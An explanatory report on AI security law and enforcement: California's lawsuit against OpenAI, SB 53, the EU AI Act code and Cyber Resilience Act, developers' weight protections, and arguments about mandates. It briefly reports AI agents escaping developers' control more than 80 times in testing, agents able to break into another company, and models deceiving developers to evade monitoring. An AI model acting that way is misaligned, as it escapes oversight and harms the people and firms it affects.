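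The investigation has already produced information that voluntary reporting had not. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state complains, however, that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

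The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. Counting 80 incidents once for each defendant would give 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, while counting a million misled customers the same way would give $5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either amount.

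A lawsuit over broken promises gives other developers a reason to promise less or use vaguer words, because a company that has said nothing about its security is harder to accuse of deception. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish something about their security.

Four days earlier, nonprofit groups filed a separate suit under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court has ruled on either suit.

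### What the binding AI rules require

Three recent laws give some developers duties that overlap with the security agencies' advice. The EU rows in the table use the dates and penalties in the laws as adopted in 2024.

| Law | Main duty on security | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights | 1 January 2026 | $1m per violation |
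| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report flaws that attackers are using and severe incidents; build products securely | Reporting from 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

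The fines differ greatly in size. If a developer with a turnover of €10bn thinks a violation carries a 10% chance of the maximum fine, it has a reason to spend up to $100,000 to avoid one violation of SB 53 and up to €30m to avoid one of the AI Act. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real incentives are weaker.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500m in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. The law doesn't set a required level of security. An analysis of an earlier version, written for the California Assembly, called this a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The final law requires these developers to describe how they use national and international standards and industry best practice. They therefore have to take a public position on guidance like NIST's, but they can decide how much of it to follow.

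The watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI disputes. Tyler Johnston, whose group made the accusation, told Fortune (2026) that companies need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Enforcement also depends on expertise. Bonta's office announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

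The law's reporting requirement leaves out many incidents. A developer must report the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. It must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A developer would not normally have to report an intruder who copied the weights and kept quiet. Many of OpenAI's 80 incidents would not require a report either, which may be why the public learned of the number from a lawsuit.

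Developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that decline must show compliance some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter is more specific than the 2023 Guidelines about protecting weights. A signer must name the kinds of attacker it means to keep out, a choice the Guidelines let developers avoid. The list must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, but the code does not require protection against the most capable states. An appendix sets objectives such as limiting which staff can reach the weights and having outside testers check the defences. A signer may use other methods if they achieve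 the same objectives.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. This would cover a flaw in an AI company's desktop app, but not necessarily the theft of weights from its research systems, because the duty concerns the security of the product. Authorities have received these reports for less than three months. Over time, the reports could provide a count of AI incidents that doesn't depend on which companies choose to disclose them, which is currently missing.

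### New documents and new practice

The new laws have led developers to publish new documents, such as the fuller safety frameworks that came out as the deadlines approached. It is harder to tell whether the laws have improved security, and the dates of the main promises about model weights suggest that they may not have.

| Developer | Before the EU duties applied (2 August 2025) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
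| Anthropic | May 2025: announces stronger protection for its weights, with limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them | December 2025: publishes a compliance framework for SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities | September 2025: keeps RAND's levels in a revised framework |
| xAI | February 2025: a draft framework says the company intends to protect its models against motivated attackers who don't work for a state | August 2025: says it has put such protection in place |

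Anthropic's limit on outgoing data, introduced in May 2025, is the clearest case of new practice in the table. Model weights are very large files, so the limit makes stealing them slow and easier to notice. But Anthropic introduced it because its own framework required it for a model with more dangerous abilities. The EU code was not yet final, and California had not passed SB 53. Anthropic may have expected both, so they could still have influenced the decision.

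Anthropic had also narrowed its promise days earlier so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The EU code, which the company signed that summer, requires signers to consider insiders. If a later version of Anthropic's framework covered sophisticated insiders again and mentioned the code, that would be good evidence that the code had changed at least a written policy.

Within weeks of the date when the EU duties began, xAI went from saying it intended to add the protection to saying it had done so. The law may have sped up the work, or the company may just have revised its draft. The only evidence that the protection exists is the company's own statement, as it was when the promise was voluntary.

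Legal duties did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, a serious failure that happened after OpenAI had signed the EU code and more than six months after SB 53 took effect. However, the attack came just before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, and we can't tell from one incident how many others the laws prevented. It would be better to check whether the rate of such incidents falls now that fines are possible. The rate should account for the number of tests each developer runs, since OpenAI's 80 incidents could come from a few hundred tests or from millions.

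### The case against mandates

A company can comply fully with a security standard and still be insecure. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens and colleagues (2020) reviewed, line by line, three US security standards for tax records, card payments and the electricity grid. They found 148 problems that could arise at an organisation that followed each one literally, as a checklist. Experts who worked with the standards examined 49 of these problems, confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations, and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere. The researchers also found no clear way to report a flaw in a standard, even though such a flaw affects every organisation that complies.

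The study shows that compliance isn't enough. It doesn't show that compliance is useless, because it didn't compare organisations that followed a standard with others that didn't. Voluntary guidance can contain the same flaws, but companies are free to depart from it, whereas an auditor may penalise them for not following a bad rule. German companies kept making staff change their passwords partly for this reason. A body that writes binding rules could reduce the problem by accepting reports of flaws, as software makers do, and by allowing alternatives that achieve the same goal, as the EU code does.

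Security investment may also be less effective when it is compulsory. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested only after one. The benefit was smaller when outside requirements had forced the investment. A hospital that has to follow a rule may spend on passing inspection instead of fixing its worst weakness.

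Part of this result may be a selection effect, since a hospital that invests voluntarily probably takes security more seriously in other ways too. A weaker measure can also do more good overall if many more organisations adopt it. For example, if a voluntary investment cuts a hospital's risk of a breach by 40% and one hospital in five makes it, the average risk falls by 8%. If a compelled investment cuts the risk by only 20% but nine in ten hospitals make it, the average risk falls by 18%. Kwon and Johnson's finding is a reason to expect less from each dollar hospitals are compelled to spend, but it doesn't settle whether a mandate is worth having.

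Binding text is also slow to change. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the Defense Department told its contracting officers to keep holding companies to the second, which dates from 2020. GAO still described the older list of 110 requirements as the rule in March 2026. The delay has a purpose, because companies need fixed requirements if they are to pay for an audit. But a rule written in 2020 would not have mentioned AI agents that could break into another company during a test, because none existed then.

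Lawmakers can reduce the risk of rules going out of date by putting the goal in the law and the details in a document that officials can revise, which is roughly how the AI Act and its code of practice work. However, a goal is harder to enforce than specific requirements, as the LabMD case showed. SB 53 avoids that difficulty by holding each developer to the specific measures it publishes. The law itself is unlikely to go out of date because it requires so little, and a developer can weaken its measures if it discloses the change.

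Cost is the most common complaint from small companies, which GAO reports make up about three-quarters of defence contractors. The Defense Department estimated that a CMMC assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. For a firm with $1m in yearly revenue, the highest figure spread over three years would be about 4% of revenue a year, not including the cost of fixing any problems. Large contractors pay a similar amount out of far larger budgets, so a uniform rule can push small competitors out.

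Contractors are less hostile to mandates than this suggests. In CyberSheath's survey, 90% supported a legal minimum for the industry and 77% thought the existing rules meaningfully improved national security, though 74% wanted an easier process. The survey covered only companies that had stayed in the market, and those that have already paid to comply have a reason to want the same rule for their competitors. CyberSheath also profits from the rules. Still, budgets don't seem to be the main obstacle, since 77% called theirs about right or more than enough.

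The argument about small firms has little force for frontier developers. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small companies from its main duties, and an audit at a hundred times the Defense Department's highest estimate would still cost less than $12m. A shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious obstacle. Testing whether an intruder could steal model weights requires skills that developers are also trying to hire. A government that makes such audits compulsory before there are enough auditors may have to suspend them, as the Defense Department's programme has already done.
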